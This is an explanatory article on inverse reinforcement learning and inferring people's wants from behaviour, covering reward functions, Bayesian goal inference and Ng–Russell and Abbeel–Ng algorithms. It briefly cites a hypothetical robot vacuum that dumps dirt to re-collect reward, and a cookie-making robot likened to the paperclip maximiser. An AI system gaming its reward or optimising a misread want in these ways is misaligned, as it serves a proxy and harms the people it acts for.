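# Inverse reinforcement learning and what behaviour can show about what people want

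## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why it was proposed for learning values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical stand-in for what a person or other agent wants, from a record of what that agent does. Engineers use it to train robots and driving software from human demonstrations, and economists use closely related methods to estimate what consumers prefer. AI safety researchers took it up because an AI system that acts on people's behalf needs an objective, and nobody knows how to write down a good one. If the system could infer what people want from their behaviour, nobody would have to write one down. The broader project of having an AI system find out what people want, instead of giving it a fixed objective, is called value learning.

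### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually describe the system's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a simple model of someone making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) describe people the same way.

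Suppose a woman is at a bus stop on her way home from work. The states of the MDP are the situations she can be in, "at the stop" and "at home". The actions are what she can do, which at the stop is either wait another five minutes or walk. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. In this example, if she waits, the bus comes and takes her home with probability 0.5, and otherwise she is still at the stop. If she walks, she is certain to get home. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so a bus that is already late is no more likely to come. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two steps ahead for 0.81.

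A reward function R gives each situation and action a number. Suppose that every five minutes of waiting is worth −1 to her, the walk is worth −3, and being at home is worth 0. A policy, written π, is a full description of what she does in each state: always wait, always walk, or toss a coin each time. The value of a policy is the reward she can expect from it in total, after discounting:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

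Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Walking has a value of −3. If she always waits, she gets a reward of −1 now and half the time is in the same position one step later, so the value V of waiting satisfies V = −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V. This gives V = −1/0.55, or about −1.82, which is higher than −3, so waiting is the better policy.

### The forward problem and the inverse one

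That calculation went from reward to behaviour, and reinforcement learning solves the same problem in cases far too large to work out by hand. IRL instead infers the reward from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as starting with an MDP that lacks a reward function and finding the one that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed. If the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, that can replace the trajectories, but usually there is only a finite record.

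Suppose an observer sees the woman wait for the bus every evening but does not know how much she dislikes walking. Let her dislike of waiting five minutes be 1, and her dislike of the walk be c. If she always picks the better option, c must be at least 1.82. The observer can infer this bound from her behaviour only by assuming that the probability is 0.5, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that she knows the odds and chooses well.

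### Where the idea came from

Economists had been inferring preferences from choices for sixty years before computer scientists named the problem inverse reinforcement learning. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what economists now call the theory of revealed preference. Economists at the time explained demand by supposing that consumers maximise their utility, which nobody could measure with any certainty. Samuelson started from purchases instead. On his account, someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

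AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that work on revealed preference mostly deals with single choices, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them. The difference matters because people do many things in a sequence only for the sake of what comes next. For example, people wait at a bus stop to catch a bus, but the wait viewed as a single choice would suggest that they like being at bus stops.

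Researchers in two other fields worked on the sequential problem early. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman treated a version of it in 1964, for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In econometrics, work John Rust published in 1987 extended the standard statistical model of one-off choices to decisions that unfold over time. In the most recent survey of the subject, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists and computer scientists started separately but arrived at very similar mathematics.

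Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he thought it might yield computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising and for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who has it. They also reported that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a difficulty the field still faces.

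Neither use involved learning human values in general. Russell and others connected IRL to human values later, when they asked how to give AI systems the right objectives. One result was cooperative IRL, in which a person and a machine work together.

### Why not simply write the reward down

The first reason to learn a reward function is that people are bad at writing one. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets a seemingly reasonable reward each time it cleans up dirt, but its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

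Driving is a less contrived case. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and further still from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. To turn this into a reward function, someone must give each item an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify such a function for driving well. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. They added that the true objective may be easy to state in English; for a driver it might be "personal happiness". But nobody can express happiness as a function of the positions and speeds of cars.

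This problem arises even in a small part of the task. Arora and Doshi consider a car that has to merge into a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings its speed closer to that of the car it must fall in behind, and −1 for the opposite. This reward accounts for speed but not for the distance to that car or to the one behind, so the designer has to tune it further.

Examples of good driving, on the other hand, are plentiful, and many have already been recorded. Researchers have data sets of real cars on motorway ramps, for instance. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Route recommendations based on it improved by 16 to 24 per cent on the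 engineers' measure of quality. An earlier project used the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths in data held back for testing.

These successes show that records of behaviour contain usable information about what people prefer. However, they involved estimating weights on things that someone had thought to record, which is far from learning values in the ordinary sense. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who learn rewards from people do not generally tie those rewards to any specific human value or ethical principle.

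### Why not simply copy the person

A system that has watched a good driver could also learn to copy the driver's actions without inferring a reward function. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a direct mapping from situations to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of learning to turn right at a particular intersection. A system using IRL would instead look for the features of the expert's whole route that explain the turn.

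The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the bus company cuts its service, and the chance of a bus in any five minutes falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A system that had copied the woman's policy would keep waiting. If it had her reward function instead, it could calculate that waiting is now worth −1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about −5.26, while walking is still worth −3, so she should walk. Russell argued along these lines in 1998 that a reward function transfers to new settings more readily than a policy, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about motorway driving, where blindly repeating an expert's path would fail because the traffic is different every time.

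Economists want to estimate preferences, and not just patterns of behaviour, for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and has varied it so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would act under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could together leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

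In all these cases the reward function has to be accurate enough for the new situation. The observer at the bus stop had learned only that the woman's penalty for walking is at least 1.82. If the penalty is 3, she should walk under the new timetable, and if it is 6, she should keep waiting.

With an accurate reward function, a system might do better than the person it watched. In chess, the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that trained on it by playing against themselves came to beat the best human players. The woman at the stop does not know where the bus is. A system with her reward function and live data on the buses could tell her to start walking at once when the bus is very late, and she would be better off by her own standard.

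Much work on IRL does not attempt this. Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy that matches the expert's on certain features, on average and over time, such as the number of collisions or the time spent in the middle lane. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of those features, such a policy must score about as well as the expert does, whatever the weights are. The method therefore guarantees near-expert performance even if it never recovers the expert's actual reward function. This is excellent for learning to do a task, but it is a warning for value learning, because a machine can perform as well as the person it watched and still be wrong about what she wanted.

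### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much a system has to learn about what a person wants depends on what the system is for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ends of a spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In narrow value learning, the system learns the goals a person is pursuing in a particular task, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. In ambitious value learning, the system learns what the person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim of ambitious value learning as a utility function (here, much the same as a reward function) that captures what humans care about, so that a system more capable than people could use it to make them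 better off than they could make themselves.

IRL's achievements in driving and route-finding are all in narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning is much harder, mainly because it requires answers to questions on which people themselves are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others, or which kinds of creature matter. This is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. Christiano doubts that in many of these cases there is any unified thing that a person wants. Behaviour also provides little evidence on such questions. Commuters choose routes every day, but hardly anyone makes a choice that bears on what civilisation should look like in a thousand years.

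The narrow approach has a problem once machines can make much better long-term plans than humans can, because someone or something has to judge those plans. Christiano still thinks the approach may achieve more than it seems to. People have some fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they use. A system that learned these goals robustly could use its full abilities to pursue them and keep asking its users about the rest. He does not claim to have shown that this would be enough.

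In discussing the ambitious version, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including records of how a person would act in any simulated environment. Even then, he argues, a system meant to do better than people needs a good model of the mistakes they make, because otherwise it will treat those mistakes as things people want. What a person does depends on what she wants, what she believes and where she goes wrong, but an observer sees only what she does. A woman who waits half an hour for a bus may hate walking, may be trusting an old timetable, or may not have thought about it.

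## Why asking for pie or fleeing a lion fits many different wants

A person who says what she wants gives an observer more information than a woman at a bus stop does, but her words still need interpreting. Suppose a guest finishes dinner at a friend's house and says, "I want pie." Usually she means that she would like to eat some. But she may have another reason for saying it, and a household robot would need to respond differently in each case.

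| Why she said it | What would help her |
|---|---|
| She wants to eat pie | Bring her a slice |
| She is being polite, because her host spent the afternoon baking | Praise the pie and bring a very small slice |
| She wants something sweet | Bring pie, or ice cream if there is no pie |
| The others are having some, and she wants to stay at the table with them | Keep the company together; a cup of tea would do |
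| She wants the remark to have an effect, such as ending an argument about politics | Help to change the subject |
| She expects to enjoy the pie, but she is too full and will not | Suggest waiting half an hour |

Serving someone a slice of pie at dinner does little harm whichever of these readings is right, so people seldom notice that they have chosen one. The choice matters more when a machine acts on its conclusion again and again. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, an essay on what it would mean for a machine to adopt a human want, gives the similar example of a robot that has learned only "human wants cookie". This robot would not know enough to help. It would turn everything it could reach into cookies, much like the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips.

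Suppose a woman walking in a game reserve sees a lion and runs. She may want to stay alive, to be far from lions whether or not they are dangerous, or to stop feeling afraid. She may also have started running before she had thought about it, without wanting anything at all.

If a woman running from a lion wants to live, a helper should get her into a vehicle or drive the lion off. If she wants to be far from lions, it should also steer her away from zoos. If she only wants the fear to stop, a sedative would be enough, and easier than moving the lion, but it could get her killed if she actually wants to live. If she ran by reflex, her running isn't evidence of what she wants, and the helper should look for other evidence. Driving the lion off is a good choice on any of the first three readings, so a cautious helper could do that without deciding between them, though it won't always have such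 an option.

### What another observation would settle

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows why an observer learns so little from seeing the woman run. The observer multiplies the probability of each reading by the chance that she would run if that reading were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. She was almost certain to run on all four readings, so if each had a probability of 25 per cent beforehand, each still has about 25 per cent afterwards.

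Suppose the observer next sees her at a zoo, where she comes face to face with a lion behind thick glass and leaves the building. The four readings no longer give the same probability of her leaving. Here is the calculation with some plausible numbers.

| Why she ran in the reserve | Chance that she would leave the lion house | Probability after she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to live | 10% | 5% |
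| She wanted to be far from lions | 80% | 40% |
| She wanted the fear to stop | 80% | 40% |
| It was a reflex | 30% | 15% |

If she trusts the glass, it makes the first reading unlikely and leaves the next two equally likely. If she thinks the lion could break it, a wish to live would also make her leave, and the three wants would stay at about 30 per cent each. The 5 per cent is the probability that a wish to live explains why she ran on that occasion, not the probability that she wants to live. A woman who ran out of fear may want to live as much as anyone.

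A pill that removed fear would distinguish between the two leading explanations for why a woman flees a lion at the zoo. If she wanted her fear to stop, she could take the pill and stay, but if she wanted to be far from lions, she would still leave.

Other explanations would remain possible however many encounters with lions we observed. A woman who wants to live for its own sake and a woman who wants to live to bring up her children would both run from a lion in the reserve and stay calm in front of one behind glass. Only a choice between her own safety and her children's welfare would tell them apart, and a woman may never face that choice. A helper might still need to know which motive she has, for instance if she asked its advice about a dangerous job that would pay for her children's education.

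### Which movements are actions

An IRL algorithm takes in a list of states and actions, so someone or something must first turn raw behaviour into one. This is easy for a driver whose car records every turn of the wheel. It is harder with a film of two pilots in a cockpit, where an action may be a slight nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot. Researchers have asked how a system should interpret such a film if someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in video would probably record a punch, and the IRL algorithm would then look for a reward that made punching worthwhile. It could not detect this mistake from the film, because the film does not show what went on in the pilot's mind before the blow.

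Experimenters can sometimes tell a reflex from a purposeful action by changing what the movement achieves. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved away twice as fast as they approached it. If they walked away from the cup, it caught up with them. The chicks kept running towards it, which suggests that they were not choosing the movement for its results. In the game reserve, the equivalent test would put the only shelter on the same side of the woman as the lion. If she was trying to stay alive, she might edge towards the shelter, but a reflex would take her away from the lion.

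Some behaviour falls between the two. Stephanie Carlson and colleagues gave young children a task called Less Is More, in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds who understand the rule still often point at the larger pile. The pointing looks deliberate. An observer who knew the rule and assumed the children were choosing well would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

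### Beliefs, and wants that serve other wants

Guides in lion country tell visitors not to run, because a lion tends to chase whatever runs. An observer who assumed the woman knew this would have to conclude that she did not much mind being caught. But if she had never heard the advice, her running would be consistent with a strong wish to live. A mistake about what she believes therefore leads to a mistake about what she wants.

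An observer also has to decide how far back to trace a want. The guest may want pie for the sugar, and the sugar to stay awake for the drive home, in which case coffee would serve her better. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* lists some factors that affect whether a person wants a cookie, such as how healthy and tasty it is and how hungry they are. A helper needs to know why the guest wants pie to tell when she would stop wanting it.

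*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a system can use these connections between wants to infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. It also argues that researchers have overlooked this because they usually represent values with simple utility functions. For example, if a system knew the woman wanted to see her children grow up, it could infer that she would want treatment for high blood pressure, even if it had never seen her visit a doctor. It would still need some other way to learn that she wanted to see her children grow up.

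### Wanting and liking

The guest who is too full for pie asks for something she will not enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting and enjoyment depend on partly separate brain systems. He and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. Yet when the researchers put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as they normally would at a sweet taste. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but gave no sign of enjoying it more.

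Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking". He and Terry Robinson proposed that addictive drugs strengthen wanting without strengthening liking, so people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. An IRL system that watched such a person go to great trouble to get the drug would infer a high reward for it. This would be right about what drives him, but a helper that took it to show what is good for him would keep giving him the drug.

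Measuring pleasure as well would help, but feelings need interpreting too. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone's disgust at escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Disgust is normally evidence that a person does not value a food, but he knows he is automatically averse to putting any insect in his mouth, so he gives the feeling less weight and partly overrides it. Statisticians call this explaining away. Once one cause accounts for the evidence, the evidence supports other causes less.

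### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson studied an extreme version of the observer's problem, which he called radical interpretation. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and must work out both what her words mean and what she believes. Suppose she makes the same sound whenever a lion appears. She may mean "lion", or she may mean "ancestor" and believe that ancestors return as lions. The interpreter can keep almost any theory of what she means by adjusting their theory of what she believes.

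Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which an interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things and broadly reasonable. He thought interpreters had to assume this, because they would have no grounds for attributing beliefs to a creature that was wrong about nearly everything. He accepted that several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. That comparison is less reassuring for a helper, because one interpretation may call for driving off a lion and another for handing out a sedative.

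In a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis gave the interpreter far more information. He supposed that she knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the workings of his brain, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis held that the answer needs constraints as well as facts. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, Lewis's version of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what the interpreter would have believed and wanted if she had lived his life. Lewis did not claim to have proved that the right constraints would leave essentially one answer, but he was convinced of it, and thought that if two remained, somebody had missed a constraint.

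If Lewis was right, the woman in the reserve probably does want to live, and the observer knows this largely because most people do. This sensible conclusion comes from the constraint rather than from her running. Even with a complete scan of her brain, the observer would still need such constraints.

Daniel Dennett described how people apply this kind of constraint every day. They predict an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do, which Dennett called the design stance. They could in principle predict it from physics instead, which he called the physical stance. To predict one another, they take the intentional stance, which means treating a person as a rational agent, working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expecting her to act accordingly. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behaviour this method reliably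 predicts.

Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he placed an order, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways. Dennett thought they would be missing a real pattern. Even so, the intentional stance does not always pick out one set of wants. Someone who takes it looks for wants that make the woman's running from the lion rational, and at least three sets of wants do so.

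### How people infer goals

Psychologists have tested how closely people's judgements follow this method. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. They built a computer model for each explanation, all using Bayes' rule:

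P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the chance that someone with this goal would act this way. The models calculate it by assuming that people usually take an efficient route, with some random error. The second term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Depending on the model, the goal can be single and fixed, change on the way, or include a stop along the route. For comparison, the researchers added a simple rule based only on the most recent move.

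In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move around a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a middle wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for B, because the direct route to B lay through the gap. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer routes and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete routes and then judged which way the dot would go from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's output and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

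| Model | Judging the goal midway | Judging it afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most routes clearly pointed to one goal. It failed when the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally and only the earlier route favoured A. In those cases, people judged A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal probability.

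The third experiment dealt with the problem of too many explanations. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that a complicated goal can always be made to fit better than a simple one. A man who makes a small detour on his way home from work may have wanted to stop at the market, but an observer could invent an errand for every wobble in his path. Bayes' rule guards against this if complicated goals start with lower probabilities. Like the model, people inferred a deliberate stop when the dot made a large detour, unless a wall explained it, and they grew more confident when the dot passed through the same place from different starting points.

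These results are good evidence that people infer goals by assuming roughly efficient action, but weaker evidence about how people reach that assumption. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, and in the first two experiments they also labelled the possible goals. Participants didn't have to consider whether a movement was a reflex, or whether an alien wanted to reach A for its own sake.

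### When the person sees the world differently

The models in those experiments also assumed that each alien knew the layout of its maze. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) consider people who have a simpler picture of a task than the observer does. The researchers call this simplified picture a construal. Their example is a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that she has the bike lane in mind might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. More likely, she has not distinguished the lane from the pavement.

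They tested the idea with simulated travellers in mazes containing square blocks, some of which had a lighter notch that travellers could walk through. Each traveller preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. The researchers recorded each of the four kinds of traveller in three mazes. The hard case was the traveller who preferred pink but did not understand notches, and who reached the pink goal in only one maze. A standard IRL program inferred with confidence that this traveller preferred yellow. A second program estimated the traveller's construal and reward together, and correctly inferred a preference for pink. Because it allowed that the blocks might look solid to the traveller, it treated the trips to yellow as only weak evidence of a preference for yellow.

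The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and 0.76 with the standard one's, although four cases are very few for a correlation. People may do worse on cases like the hard one in everyday life, because the questionnaire asked whether the traveller realised that notches were passable, and observers do not usually get such a hint.

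Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much this kind of error can cost. Let T be the real transition probabilities, T̃ the ones in the person's construal, R_max the largest possible reward in size and γ the discount factor. On the real task, the difference in performance between a learner that allows for the construal and one that ignores it is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃).

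The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as rewards far in the future matter more. This is a worst case, and the mazes show only that some loss occurs in practice. The researchers also told the second program which feature the traveller might have overlooked, an advantage it would lack outside a maze. They acknowledge that real settings have countless such features.

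In this mathematics, a traveller who lacks the concept of a notch is the same as one who wrongly believes that every block is solid. But some concepts are part of the want itself. Whether a quiche would satisfy the guest depends on what she counts as pie. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner (2019) points out that a listener learns some concepts far more easily than others. With gestures and broken Latin, a visitor to ancient Rome could get a Roman to pick out horses. To get him to pick out potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, the visitor would first have to teach him a lot of science, even though a horse is physically much more complicated. The concepts that are easy for a machine may differ from those that are easy for people, so it may draw a different lesson from the same examples. Steiner also doubts that there is always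 one thing the person meant. People have no exact definition of a heap, and what they call a heap depends on the context. He thinks the same is true of what they call good.

### Predicting people without using their wants

In *Training human models is an unsolved problem*, Steiner argues that a system that learns to predict people very well need not pick up human concepts such as wanting. He begins with a model that has separate parts for beliefs and values, which engineers adjust until it predicts people's behaviour. If the engineers assume that people always choose well, the model has to represent lottery tickets and driving without a seat belt as valuable in themselves. If they allow for laziness and bias, error can explain more of what people do, so behaviour gives less evidence about values.

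Engineers could instead give the system a very flexible model and train it only to predict. Steiner suspects that any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people in some other way. In the extreme case, Dennett's Martians could use physics to predict every step the woman took away from the lion, but a helper could not look up what she wanted in that physics. It would not contain mistakes either, since atoms do not make any. Steiner has come to lean towards the view that engineers may have to train a system specifically to think about people as people think about one another, though he offers no proof.

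Language models complicate his argument, because the text they learn to predict is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* reports a test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The prompt described Garry Kasparov playing chess against the computer Deep Blue for $700,000 and making a move that was not his best, then asked whether he really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. It treated the move as a mistake, as most people would, rather than as evidence that he wanted to lose.

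One question about a famous chess player is a small test, but it shows that training on text can give a model at least some of the human way of describing people. But such a model learns what people would say about Kasparov, and people can be wrong. Steiner describes this problem for a machine that learns a concept from human examples. The theory that best fits the examples is "whatever people would give as an example", so a machine that learned to recognise strawberries this way would accept a plastic one realistic enough to fool people.

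## How a reward function is computed from behaviour

An IRL algorithm can compute a reward function from behaviour recorded as a list of states and actions. It also needs information about where each action leads and a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a person with a given reward function would act. The earliest algorithms assume that the person always takes the best action. Most later ones assume only that she takes better actions more often, so her mistakes provide information about her reward function.

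### The condition a reward has to meet

Ng and Russell's first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a person's complete policy. Its basic form assigns rewards to states, not actions, so the walk in the bus stop example needs its own state. Suppose that if the woman leaves the stop, she spends five minutes on the road and then reaches home. As before, waiting takes her home with probability 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and she always waits.

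Her policy is optimal if, in every state, the action she takes leads to a future at least as good as any other action would. Write a₁ for the action she takes in each state, a for an alternative, P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and V for the value of each state under her policy. The reward for the state she is in now is the same whatever she does next, so it drops out of the comparison:

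P_a₁ V ≥ P_a V for every alternative a.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP_a₁V. Rearranging gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Putting this into the comparison gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every alternative a.

A policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when this holds. The part in front of R is a difference in time. It compares how long she would spend in each state if she kept to her policy with how long she would spend there if she departed from it once, with later time discounted. If she waits instead of walking, she spends 10/11 of a five-minute step more at the stop, one step less on the road and 1/11 of a step more at home. The condition is therefore

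(10/11) R(stop) − R(road) + (1/11) R(home) ≥ 0.

A reward of −1 for the road and 0 elsewhere meets the condition. So does a reward of 1 for the stop and 0 elsewhere, which would mean that the woman likes being at the bus stop.

A reward of zero everywhere also meets the condition in every problem, because it makes the left side zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal too. Under this reward, waiting is no better or worse than any other action.

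### Picking one answer

Ng and Russell used a linear programme to choose among the rewards that pass. A linear programme maximises a linear quantity within linear limits, which computers can do quickly even for large problems. Theirs maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the condition above and to a cap, R_max, on the size of each reward. The first term measures how much better her action is than the next best one, added up over all states. In the second, ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the rewards, and the weight λ sets how strongly the programme favours rewards that are zero in most states. The cap is there because otherwise doubling every reward could double the first term without end.

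With a cap of 1, these are the programme's answers for the woman at the stop.

| λ | Stop | Road | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.09 to 0.91 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.91 to 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row gives the natural interpretation, that she dislikes the walk. The programme returns it only for a narrow range of λ, and for most smaller values it returns a reward function in which she enjoys standing at the stop. Her behaviour is the same in every row, so the observer cannot use it to choose λ. Komanduru and Honorio point out that Ng and Russell chose the two terms to get a unique solution.

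Komanduru and Honorio's own version finds the smallest reward for which her action beats every alternative by at least 1, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Applied at the stop, the only place where she has a real choice, it gives −1 for the road and 0 elsewhere. They also considered an observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. A reward is correct if it makes her policy optimal, and with n states and k actions, the number of samples that guarantees a correct reward grows in proportion to n² log(nk). The number also grows as the gap between her best and second-best actions shrinks, and at an exact tie no finite number is enough.

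### Matching feature counts

A table with one reward per state is impractical for a motorway, where the cars' positions and speeds can combine in too many ways to list. Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which works from a finite record of behaviour, instead gives weights to a few features, such as average speed. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it as a loop that sets the weights so that the expert scores higher than a collection of other policies, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats.

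Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into their method for matching an expert's features. They represent a policy by its feature counts, the discounted total of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the value of policy π is w · μ(π). The algorithm takes as input the expert's feature counts, averaged over the demonstrations, and proceeds as follows.

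1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed size limit, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, no set of weights within the limit puts the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. This applies to the true weights, which are unknown, so at least one policy on the list scores within ε of the expert under them. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the highest possible score is 10, and about 5,300 demonstrations are enough, even in the worst case, to come within 1 point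 of the expert with 95 per cent probability.

The algorithm outputs a list of policies. A person can choose one, or a program can pick one at random at the start of each trip so that the average feature counts match the expert's. If the expert spends half of every trip in the middle lane, a car that stays in that lane for one whole trip and avoids it for the next has the same average, although it drives quite differently.

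### When people do not always choose the best action

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the woman never makes mistakes. If she waits at 95 per cent of her decisions and walks at the other 5 per cent, both actions must be optimal, and therefore equally good. An observer would have to conclude that she has no preference between them, which is clearly wrong.

The usual remedy is to assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, according to the rule

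P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. (A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose the worse option.)

Economists derive the same formula in another way. They assume that each option's reward shifts by a random amount every time a person chooses, perhaps because of a passing mood, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. If these random amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly.

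Suppose someone chooses between pie and cake 100 times and picks pie 73 times. Nothing follows from the choice except the dessert, so Q is just the reward. Dividing the formula for pie by the formula for cake and taking logarithms gives

β × (R(pie) − R(cake)) = log(73/27) ≈ 1.

Pie is worth 1 more than cake to her if β is 1, but only 0.5 more if β is 2, which would mean she is choosing more carefully. Her choices depend only on the product of β and the gap in value. With 100 choices, sampling error means that product could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.44. More choices would narrow the range but would not separate β from the gap.

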